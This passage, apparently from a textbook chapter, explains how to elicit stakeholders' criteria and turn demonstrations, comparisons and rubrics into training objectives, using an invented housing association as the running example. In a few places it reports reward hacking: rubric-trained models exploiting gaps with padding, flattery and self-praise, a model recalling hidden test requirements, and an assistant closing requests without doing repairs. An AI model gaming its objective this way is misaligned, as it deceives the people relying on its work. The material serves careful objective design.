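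The direct evidence for combining media is weaker than this argument. It comes mainly from the two Aalborg teams, whose circumstances also favoured them. None of the teaching experiments gave the same learner both demonstrations and words. Sumers and colleagues do suggest starting with demonstrations to show the general behaviour, then correcting the details in words. Berry and Ou worked in a similar order on the drawing program, writing the manual after Berry had used several prototypes. Writing has also become more directly useful for learned systems, because developers can train some models on written principles as well as examples.

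The invented association can follow this order for most of its wishes. Staff and tenants look at the mock-ups, and the team writes down the reason for each objection. Safety rules are an exception. The team should write the rule about gas before it shows anyone a mock-up, because a mock-up with six requests may not include a gas leak, and nobody will object to a mistake they can't see. The team should then add a gas leak to the next mock-up to check that the people who approved the rule also approve of its effect on the rest of the queue.

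## Confirming intent by having stakeholders judge concrete outputs

A mock-up shows stakeholders a few outputs that the team picked. The stakeholders' objections are useful, but they don't establish how the same people would judge other outputs. Before a developer derives an objective from this feedback, the stakeholders should judge a larger sample of outputs from a working prototype and explain each judgment.

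### The procedure

1. *Sample.* The developer collects about 20 outputs and puts each one next to the request it answers. Most come at random from what the prototype produces, and a few contain known mistakes.
2. *Grade.* Each stakeholder works alone, marks every output acceptable or unacceptable, and gives a reason, at least for each rejection.
3. *Write criteria.* The group turns the reasons into statements that are true or false of an output, such as "The reply names a day for the visit."
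4. *Regrade.* Everyone grades the earlier outputs again under the new criteria. If a criterion rejects an output that people still want to accept, they change the criterion.
5. *Repeat.* The developer draws a fresh batch. The group stops when a batch leads nobody to add, drop or reword a criterion.

Graders need to see the request because the same reply can suit one tenant and fail another. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with teaching experience check AI-written comments on students' programs. In about 70% of 178 decisions, the participants worked with the student's code as well as the comment.

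Having each stakeholder grade the outputs alone preserves the disagreements that the team is looking for. If the manager of the invented housing association says first that a reply is fine, a repair worker may decide that his doubt isn't worth mentioning.

### Why one round is not enough

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a catch-22 and names it criteria drift. Because of it, the criteria from a first round are provisional.

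They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 proposed criteria, which the user could edit, and then wrote several candidate checks for each one. Each check was a short program or an instruction to another language model, and it passed or failed each output. Meanwhile, the user graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those grades.

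Nine practitioners who build products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They started with a task in which GPT-3.5 picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model gave such answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

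One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A developer who trained on those grades would be fitting a rule the participant no longer agreed with. Regrading is meant to prevent this, and several participants went back and changed their grades.

Two people can also agree on the words of a criterion and mean different things. Everyone in the study had a rule against hashtags. One participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted "Nike" in the answer without the hash sign. Both received the same check, a program that looked for the "#" character, but it matched only the second participant's grades. The team should therefore store every criterion with one output that passes it and one that fails.

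At the end, participants rated their agreement that the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low confidence mainly to participants still being unsure of their own criteria while they graded. Three participants also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind for a single verdict and asked to grade each criterion separately. A workable compromise is to give each output one overall verdict and, if it is rejected, note which criterion it failed.

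### What human choice of criteria added

In a separate test without the practitioners, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria automatically. *Coverage*, $C$, is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch. The *false failure rate*, $F$, is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. The researchers combined them into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of $C$ and $1-F$:

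$$\frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}.$$

This score is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and also leave most good ones alone.

| | Summaries of doctor–patient calls | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, of which bad | 84, of which 27 | 100, of which 49 |
| Number of checks, automatic criteria | 5 | 9 |
| Number of checks, human-chosen criteria | 3 | 4 |
| Coverage, automatic criteria | 33% | 49% |
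| Coverage, human-chosen criteria | 33% | 73% |
| False failure rate, either way | 10% | 39% |
| Alignment score, automatic criteria | 48% | 54% |
| Alignment score, human-chosen criteria | 48% | 66% |

With human choice, the checks caught about 36 bad product descriptions instead of 24, but they also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. For the medical calls, human choice made the set of checks shorter but no better, and two-thirds of the bad summaries still got through.

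The humans in this test were the researchers, two of whom had already graded every output, so they knew what tended to go wrong. A stakeholder seeing the outputs for the first time might do worse. The two tools also select their checks differently, so the gain may not come only from the criteria.

### Whether a criterion holds beyond the case it came from

Current models would write better checks than GPT-4 did in the EvalGen study two years ago. The way people grade is less likely to have changed, and later studies have found the same drift. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people with experience of automatic grading to refine a model's scores for essays, CVs, products or patients. Participants again found their criteria gradually, by engaging with the outputs. Eight experts then used the finished tool, Attune, which derives criteria by comparing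 records in pairs. They accepted most of its criteria but added some of their own. One expert added the patient's age after noticing that the same loss of blood is more dangerous for a child than for an adult. The study shares three authors with the EvalGen study, so it isn't an independent replication.

Drift leaves a practical problem because when a team writes a criterion from someone's reason for rejecting one reply, nobody knows how that criterion will affect the other replies. Tang and colleagues found this in a formative study, which is done to inform a tool's design. Twelve people with teaching experience edited AI-written comments on student programs, and an early version of the tool inferred a rule from each edit in the form "when this is the case, then make this change". The participants could not verify whether a rule would hold beyond the case it came from, and they hesitated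 to apply it widely.

ValiAssist, the tool that followed, highlights the passages in other submissions that triggered each condition. Sixteen instructors compared it with a version that used criteria in plain language. The finished comments met 91% of the instructor's own criteria with ValiAssist and 57% with the other version. The instructors also had to repair criteria with planted faults. Their repaired criteria classified 77% of test cases correctly with ValiAssist and 32% without it.

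The 91% result shows that the comments followed each instructor's criteria, but not that the criteria were good. In a separate test, the rules ValiAssist inferred were right about whether they applied in only 68% of 240 cases. Each instructor used each version for about half an hour, on beginners' exercises from one university. There is a stronger case for seeing where a criterion applies before adopting it than for using this particular tool.

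A team without such a tool can get some of the benefit from step 4. Suppose somebody in the invented association rejects a reply to a tenant with a newborn because it doesn't give the out-of-hours number. The obvious criterion is "Give the number if there is a newborn." When the group applies this to the earlier replies, they see that it is too narrow, because a tenant on home oxygen wouldn't get the number.

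The same criterion can also matter more in one case than in another. An emergency surgeon in the Attune study wanted altered consciousness to count for more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. Stakeholders can also have preferences about how criteria combine. A teaching assistant preferred to mark essays by adding and subtracting points. The team should ask how to weigh and combine the criteria while the stakeholders are still present, because the developer will need to know.

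Having a language model do the regrading saves time, but the model may not follow the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. The test kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so a model that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. Models from the open Gemma and Llama families did so in 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been flawed, and stronger judges may do better. A team can easily run the same test by reversing two or three of its own criteria before it trusts a model with regrading.

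### Discovery or suggestion

Researchers disagree about how to interpret criteria drift. People may be discovering what they wanted all along, which would make their later criteria a better record of their intent than the earlier ones. But seeing the outputs may instead be changing what they want, so that the later criteria partly reflect the prototype.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) found signs of both. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay people who had used such services, and five language models. They all wrote criteria for three tasks after reading only each task's instructions, such as a request for weight-loss advice. They then saw three AI-written answers to each task and revised or added criteria.

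Stakeholders seem to have discovered some of the new criteria by judging outputs. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. She had already excluded specific diets such as the ketogenic diet, so the answer probably reminded her of others she had not thought to name.

Other criteria seem to have been suggested by the answers themselves. After reading an answer that began by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say so right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before seeing the answers and an average of 4.2 afterwards. The criteria from experts, lay people and models also became more alike after all three had seen the same answers, often because the criteria called for features those answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model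 learns the peculiarities of its training data.

The convergence is not conclusive, because if clear headings are simply good, people who had not thought of them will agree on them once they see some. The researchers also suggest that the answers narrowed people's attention, since some topics had fewer criteria in the second phase. For example, the dietitians' average number of criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. But the second count covers only criteria that people added or revised, so a dietitian who had already written what she wanted had no reason to repeat it.

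Shankar and colleagues lean towards a third view, that some criteria never exist independently of the outputs. They compare graders to judges in a court, who keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. A changing standard is reasonable for someone checking a product week by week, but more awkward for someone who needs an objective, because training will push the system towards whatever standard the graders held at the time.

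The two participants may have relaxed their rule about proper nouns because they realised it was too strict for the purpose. They may also have lowered their standard to what a weak model could manage, and an objective built on the lower standard would not reward a stronger model for exceeding it. The team can ask directly, "Would you still accept this if the system could do better?" and record two thresholds, one for what people will tolerate in the first release and one for what training should aim at.

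### Checks that tell the two apart

Three changes to the procedure give evidence about which process is at work.

| Check | If people discover what they want | If the outputs shape their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different people grade in different orders | Their final criteria resemble each other | Their final criteria depend on what each saw first |
| People write criteria before and after viewing | New criteria mostly concern faults and gaps | New criteria mostly describe features the outputs already have |
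| People regrade some outputs weeks later | The new criteria persist | The new criteria fade, or follow the latest outputs |

Szymanski and colleagues varied the order in which people saw the tasks and answers, which helps to cancel out order effects but doesn't measure them. A teacher in the Attune study suspected an order effect in her own grading, saying that without a rubric it is easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays. To measure such an effect, a team has to compare the criteria of people who graded in different orders.

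When stakeholders write their criteria before seeing any outputs, the team has a record that the outputs haven't influenced. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this especially for experts, whose professional standards shouldn't depend on what one model tends to produce. They are less concerned about lay people, who are well placed to react to layout and wording. In the invented association, staff would write down what makes a reply unsafe before seeing any replies, while tenants could read the replies first.

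This comparison is stronger if half the graders see outputs from a different prototype, because both explanations predict that graders will converge when they all see the same outputs. If one group sees bulleted replies, the other sees plain paragraphs, and each asks for the format it saw, the graders probably took their criterion from the outputs.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, along with AI-generated ideas. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement between repeated ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, a shift of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could not confidently be called a real change of mind. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could have been chance. The idea's position in the list and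 the quality of the ideas before it had no significant effect.

The importance people gave to each criterion, such as originality or clarity, also stayed about the same. This is mild evidence against the view that people's standards change with what they see. But the researchers supplied a fixed list of eight criteria, so nobody could add one, and adding criteria was one of the two changes seen in the EvalGen study.

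Zhang and colleagues also fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea (−0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45). They conclude that fitting a system to one round of judgements gives gains that don't last. However, the interval includes a modest real gain, so the result is better read as a warning about measurement. To tell whether a new version is better, a team should include a few old outputs in every session, because their scores would also rise if people were simply grading more generously.

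Regrading the same outputs after a delay also helps separate drift from inconsistency. If a grader reverses three verdicts and all three involve the same criterion, that criterion has probably changed, but reversals that share no common reason, with some verdicts becoming kinder and others harsher, are probably noise.

### Twenty draft replies and two graders

In the invented association, Ruth answers the phones and Colin repairs boilers. Each writes down a few criteria and then grades the same 20 draft replies as fit or unfit to send. Ruth grades them in order and Colin in reverse. The grades are also invented.

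| First round | Colin: fit | Colin: unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: fit | 11 | 5 |
| Ruth: unfit | 1 | 3 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.70. Some of this would happen even if they graded at random, because both pass most replies. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

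$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ruth passes 16 of the 20 replies (0.8) and Colin passes 12 (0.6). By chance, both would pass a reply with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. So $p_e$ is 0.56, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.32.$$

The written reasons are more useful than the number. In four of the five replies that only Colin rejected, the assistant promises a visit on a named day for a job that needs a spare part, and nobody has checked that the part is in stock. Ruth had passed these replies because her criterion was "The reply gives the tenant a date." When she reads Colin's reasons, she remembers how many callers complain about visits that came to nothing. They rewrite the criterion together:

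*The reply names a day only if any part the job needs is in stock. Otherwise it says when the tenant will hear the date.*

Ruth now rejects the four replies. Regrading also catches reply 20, which she and Colin had both passed although it makes the same kind of promise. Colin had graded it first, before he thought of the question of parts.

| After regrading | Colin: fit | Colin: unfit |
|---|---|---|
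| Ruth: fit | 10 | 1 |
| Ruth: unfit | 1 | 8 |

Raw agreement is now 0.90. Each of them passes 11 replies, so $p_e$ is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa rises to about 0.80.

This improvement is partly circular, because they wrote the criterion while looking at these replies. Researchers who need reliable grades settle their definitions first, then measure agreement on cases they graded independently. Tang and colleagues did this when two of them sorted instructors' criteria by purpose, and reached a kappa of 0.86 on 30 examples. Kappa is also imprecise with only 20 replies, and a rough 95% interval for the first value runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

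Kappa can mislead if the sample contains very few bad replies. Suppose that Ruth and Colin pass the same 18 of 20 replies, and each rejects a different one of the remaining two. Their raw agreement is 0.90, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. They never agreed that a reply was bad, so the team has no evidence that they share an idea of what a bad reply is. The known mistakes in the sample help to avoid this problem.

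High agreement between two staff members doesn't show what tenants want. A tenant might prefer a provisional date to none, as long as it is labelled provisional. The association needs to run the same exercise with tenants and keep their grades separate from the staff's.

The new criterion about dates probably reflects an existing need. It conflicts with what the drafts did, and staff had complained about second trips long before anyone built a prototype. The criterion that a reply should open by thanking the tenant is more doubtful, because Ruth added it only after grading and 17 of the 20 drafts already did it. Three weeks later, the developer shows her a few replies with the thanks removed. If she passes them without comment, the criterion came from the drafts and the team can drop it.

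### When to stop

The second batch of 20 replies includes one that tells a tenant her damp wall is "only condensation". Ruth and Colin add a criterion that a reply must not call a fault minor before anyone has inspected it, and they regrade the first batch. They make no changes after the third batch, so they stop, as the rule requires.

One batch that prompts no changes to the criteria is weaker evidence than it seems that the criteria are complete. Even if 14% of all replies would make somebody change a criterion, a random batch of 20 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. For two such batches in a row, the same 5% chance corresponds to about 7% of replies. None of these studies tested a stopping rule, so the number of batches without changes to require depends on how much harm a missed criterion could do.

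Graders may also raise no objections to a batch because they are tired. EvalGen's grading screen had an "I'm Tired" button, and some participants stopped grading for that reason. To check for this, the developer can include a reply with an obvious fault in each batch and disregard the batch's results if nobody rejects it.

Three of the experts who used Attune added criteria, found that no record in the set met them, and took this as a sign that the tool's list was complete. This result shows only that the set contained no such cases. For example, if none of the 60 invented replies concerns a gas leak, a criterion about gas won't change any of their grades, but the team should still keep it.

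The decision to stop grading is also temporary. Shankar and colleagues point out that a new model or a reworded prompt produces different outputs, which can make the criteria drift again. The invented association therefore records which version of the prototype Ruth and Colin judged, and keeps the 60 replies with their grades and reasons. When the developer changes the model, Ruth and Colin grade a new batch mixed with a few old replies, and restart the loop if a criterion changes.

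## Turning demonstrations, comparisons and criteria into a training objective

The invented housing association now has 40 ranked winter requests with the staff's replies, 60 draft replies with grades and reasons, and a short list of criteria. A developer still has to derive a training objective from this material. The five common ways to do this require different things from stakeholders.

| Method | What stakeholders supply | What the developer adds | In the invented association |
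|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Complete demonstrations that are good enough to copy | A model that can reproduce them | The 40 winter requests and replies |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, and an account of what else the person could have done | Features that might matter, and a way to predict the results of each choice | The same requests, plus who was on duty each day |
| Success classifier | Examples of finished results | Ordinary situations for contrast | Repairs that tenants confirmed as done |
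| Bradley–Terry reward model | Choices between two outputs | A model that scores outputs | Ruth and Colin choose between two replies to the same request |
| Rubric or tests | Criteria, their importance, and examples that pass and fail | A grader that applies them | Points for naming a hazard, giving a date and being courteous |

### Imitating demonstrations

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to do what a person did in the same situation, as the robot arm that worked from sketches learned to do. If $a_i$ is the action that the person took in situation $s_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, training minimises

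$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

A recorded action adds 0.69 to the total if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.05. A language model can learn the staff's replies this way, one word at a time. This method produces a policy without anyone having to define a reward.

The objective measures resemblance to the record, so it rewards copying habits as much as deliberate choices. If the invented association's staff apologised for frozen pipes in most of their winter replies, the assistant may apologise for them in July. Imitation also can't use bad examples, such as mock-up C, which put heating faults above a burning fuse box, because the formula has no term for actions to avoid.

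Mistakes can also accumulate. If the assistant sends an unclear reply, the tenant may send an irritated second message. The records contain few such messages because the staff's replies were mostly clear, so the assistant's next reply is likely to be worse.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a person's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. One common version assumes that people usually choose the better course of action but sometimes don't. If $\varphi(\tau)$ lists the features of a course of action $\tau$, and $w$ lists their weights, the probability that a person chooses $\tau$ is

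$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(w \cdot \varphi(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(w \cdot \varphi(\tau')\big)},$$

where the sum covers everything the person could have done. In the invented association, the features of a day's schedule might be the hours that tenants spend in danger and the hours they spend without heating. The developer then finds the weights as follows:

1. Start with a guess.
2. Work out how a policy with those weights would behave.
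3. Compare the average features of its behaviour with those of the staff's behaviour.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

If staff left tenants in danger for five hours on average and the policy would leave them in danger for nine, the penalty for each hour of danger is too small.

Unlike imitation, a reward can score choices nobody has demonstrated. If the association hires a second electrician, the old schedules are out of date, but the reward can still rank new ones.

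This takes a lot of computation, because step 2 means solving a reinforcement learning problem in every round. The inferred reward also depends on what the developer believes the staff could have done. Suppose staff left a damp bedroom for nine days because the only surveyor was ill. A developer who doesn't know about the illness will infer that damp hardly matters. And many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, "heating first" and "danger to health first" both fit the winter records.

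### Learning to recognise a finished result

Stakeholders can often recognise a finished job even if they can't do it themselves. A *success classifier* is a model that learns to distinguish examples of finished results from ordinary situations. The developer usually trains the classifier first and then uses its output as the reward.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, removed the separate reward. Their classifier predicts directly whether an action will lead to success later. If $C(s,a)$ is its output for action $a$ in situation $s$, and training gives suitable weights to the two kinds of example, then

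$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1 - C(s,a)} = p(\text{success later} \mid s, a),$$

where early success counts for more than late success. An output of 0.2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.25. The classifier learns to give a high output for the success examples. For any other situation, its training target depends on its own current prediction for the situation that came next. High predictions therefore spread backwards from finished jobs to the steps that lead to them, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predictions.

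The tests covered seven simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 200 examples of the final state for each. The method did better than earlier ones on all seven. It learned to hammer in a nail and to pick objects out of a bin, while the other methods made no progress on either. However, the classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, so a developer shouldn't read them as real probabilities. The method also struggled with harder tasks when it had only camera images.

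A set of successes doesn't show how often each approach fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a situation counts as success is

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success}) \; p(\text{success})}{p(s)},$$

and the examples give no information about $p(s)$, which is how often the person was in that situation at all. Suppose that the invented association collects 50 successful repairs, and that staff arranged 40 of them by phone and 10 by text message. Phoning looks better. But if staff phoned 80 tenants and texted only 10, phoning worked half the time and texting worked every time.

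Developers therefore have to make an assumption, usually that the person encountered each situation as often as the system does. Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample in which a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. The robot would then treat high shelves as the better place, although they are harder for it to reach. They also describe an alternative that assumes the worst about the missing frequencies, which encourages the policy to reach many kinds of success rather than only the easiest. A simpler remedy for the hypothetical association is to keep records of failed repairs too.

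The team also needs to check what its examples have in common. If every successful repair has the status "closed", the classifier may learn to recognise closed requests, and an assistant can close a request without repairing anything.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two replies than to score one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts such choices into scores. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

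$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference between the scores matters.

To train a reward model, the developer gives it pairs of replies and adjusts it so that the replies people chose get higher scores. The usual loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the two replies score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the first and 1.31 when they chose the second. The trained reward model can score replies that nobody has compared.

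A probability of 73% can describe one person who is unsure, or a group in which 73% firmly prefer one reply and 27% firmly prefer the other. Pooling choices from the invented association's staff and tenants can therefore hide a disagreement, just as averaging their urgency ratings would, so the developer should first fit a model to each group's choices separately.

A choice between replies also doesn't show why the person made it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can derive a preference from a list of the criteria each reply meets, but can't derive the list from the preference. If Ruth keeps choosing replies that give a date, and those replies happen to be longer, the reward model may learn to prefer longer replies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that reward models of this kind tend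 to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. When Ruth and Colin note which criterion a rejected reply failed, they record information that a comparison alone would leave out.

The formula may also misdescribe how people choose. When people compare longer sequences of events, the standard method assumes that they add up the reward from each step. Someone might instead judge a half-finished repair by how well it could still turn out. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a poor model of people's preferences can produce a poor approximation of what they want. Their three studies tested whether researchers can influence people to express preferences the way a model assumes. The wording of a team's question to stakeholders is therefore part of the method, since "Which reply would you send?" and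 "Which reply is more polite?" will produce different objectives.

### Applying a rubric

To turn a rubric into a reward, a grader checks each criterion separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when a reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward in Gunjal and colleagues' version is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between requests with long and short rubrics. The researchers also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which left the weighting to the grader.

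In their training loop, a strong language model read a question and a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for that question. The small model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each one. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more probable. In one experiment, they trained the model in different ways on 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench.

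| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The gap between imitation and rubrics is large, but HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained with rubrics has an advantage on it. Rubrics written without reference answers scored about the same as rating against a reference answer. Most of the rubrics' advantage over that rating therefore depended on what an expert or a stronger model had put into them. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than criteria written for each question. The invented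 association would likewise need different criteria for a gas leak and a dripping tap.

A grader that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred a trained medical model to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. The rubric gave credit for completeness but did little to penalise padding, factual errors and irrelevance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery and self-praise to the known exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step to make such exploits harder.

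### Repairing a rubric with comparisons

Suppose the invented association gives a reply 3 points for naming the hazard, 2 for giving a date and 1 for courtesy. A tenant reports a burning smell from her fuse box. One draft reply bluntly warns her of a fire risk and contains nothing else. The other thanks her warmly and promises an electrician on Thursday, but doesn't mention the risk. Both earn 3 points. Staff always prefer the blunt reply, because the other could leave her using the electricity until Thursday.

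To find this tie without having to spot it in the rubric, the developer takes pairs of replies that Ruth, Colin and their colleagues have compared and writes each choice as a condition on the weights $w_h$, $w_d$ and $w_c$ for hazard, date and courtesy.

| Staff prefer | To | Condition | With weights 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | Date and courtesy | $w_h > w_d + w_c$ | Fails, because 3 is not greater than 3 |
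| Hazard and date | Hazard and courtesy | $w_d > w_c$ | Holds |
| Date and courtesy | Date only | $w_c > 0$ | Holds |

Raising the weight for the hazard to 4 satisfies all three conditions, and the blunt warning now wins 4 points to 3. *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same problem. It weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3, so an answer could make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion.

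The size of the difference matters as well. If the developer treats the points as Bradley–Terry scores, a difference of 1 implies that staff will choose the warning 73% of the time, but in fact they always choose it. A weight of 6 raises the difference to 3 and the predicted rate to 95%. No finite weight reaches 100%, so an automatic fit to unanimous choices will keep increasing the weight unless the developer limits it. A limit is also sensible because, with a weight of 100, the warning alone earns 97% of the possible points, which leaves the assistant little incentive to add a date.

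*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) provides a quick check for this kind of fault, called *failure score retention*. It is the largest share of the score that a reply can get if it fails only one essential criterion. If naming the hazard is the only essential criterion, a reply that omits it gets 50% of the points under the original weights, 43% when its weight is 4, and 33% when its weight is 6. The team can then ask staff whether a reply that doesn't mention a fire risk should get a third of the points.

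Sometimes no set of weights will work. Suppose that staff prefer a date to courtesy when the reply names the hazard, but prefer courtesy to a date when it doesn't, because a tenant who reads "Thursday" may assume that it is safe to wait. The first preference requires $w_d > w_c$ and the second requires $w_c > w_d$. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses comparisons to find all the weights that fit a person's choices, and an empty result shows that simple addition can't represent those choices. In this case the developer has to change the formula. One option is to multiply by the hazard criterion,

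$$r = c_h \, (w_h + w_d c_d + w_c c_c),$$

so that a reply to a dangerous fault earns nothing unless it names the hazard. For a dripping tap, $c_h$ is simply 1. The drawback is that all replies that omit the hazard now score zero, so training can't tell which of them is nearest to being acceptable.

Research on how much weights matter gives mixed results. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights in ten settings. The official weights lowered accuracy in four and made no difference in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled pairs raised accuracy in nine, though learning them requires labels and risks overfitting. Importance weights can fail because a criterion's influence also depends on how much replies differ on it. For example, if a grader gives partial marks and two replies differ by 0.1 on the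 hazard and 0.8 on courtesy, the courtesy difference outweighs the hazard difference under the original weights, by 0.8 points to 0.3.

Learning separate weights for each kind of task can help too. In *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, a single set of learned weights agreed with human preferences 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for separate weights for each task. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from reweighting and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. The results may differ because its initial importance scores came from the program that wrote the rubric, whereas *EcomWriteBench* learned its weights from people's choices. A team should probably get the criteria right first, then use comparisons to correct the weights, and repeat the comparisons whenever the criteria drift.

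### Tests that reject correct work

For software, developers can replace the grader with automatic tests and reward a program only if it passes all of them. Somebody still has to write the tests, even though they seem more objective than a rubric. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often such tests were faulty in a well-known set of 500 programming problems. In each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in real software, and hidden tests check its repair. Three experts had reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones before the set's release in 2024.

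In the new audit, at least six experienced engineers independently examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the repair. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
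- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set. But even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the full set.

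If SWE-bench Verified's tests were used as a training objective instead of an evaluation, they would penalise correct repairs and reward any method of guessing the hidden requirement. The audit found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, for example, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

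Criteria for replies can have the same two faults. In the invented association, a check for the words "fire risk" is too narrow, because it rejects "this could start a fire". A check that every reply offers a two-hour slot is too wide if the assistant's instructions ask only for a date. The team can find these faults by running each check on replies that Ruth and Colin have already approved and reading the replies it rejects.

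### How experts write rewards by hand

Developers can also write a reward directly, which they mostly do by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards for self-driving systems. In all eight publications for which they described the process, they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then observed 30 people designing a reward. All had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students.

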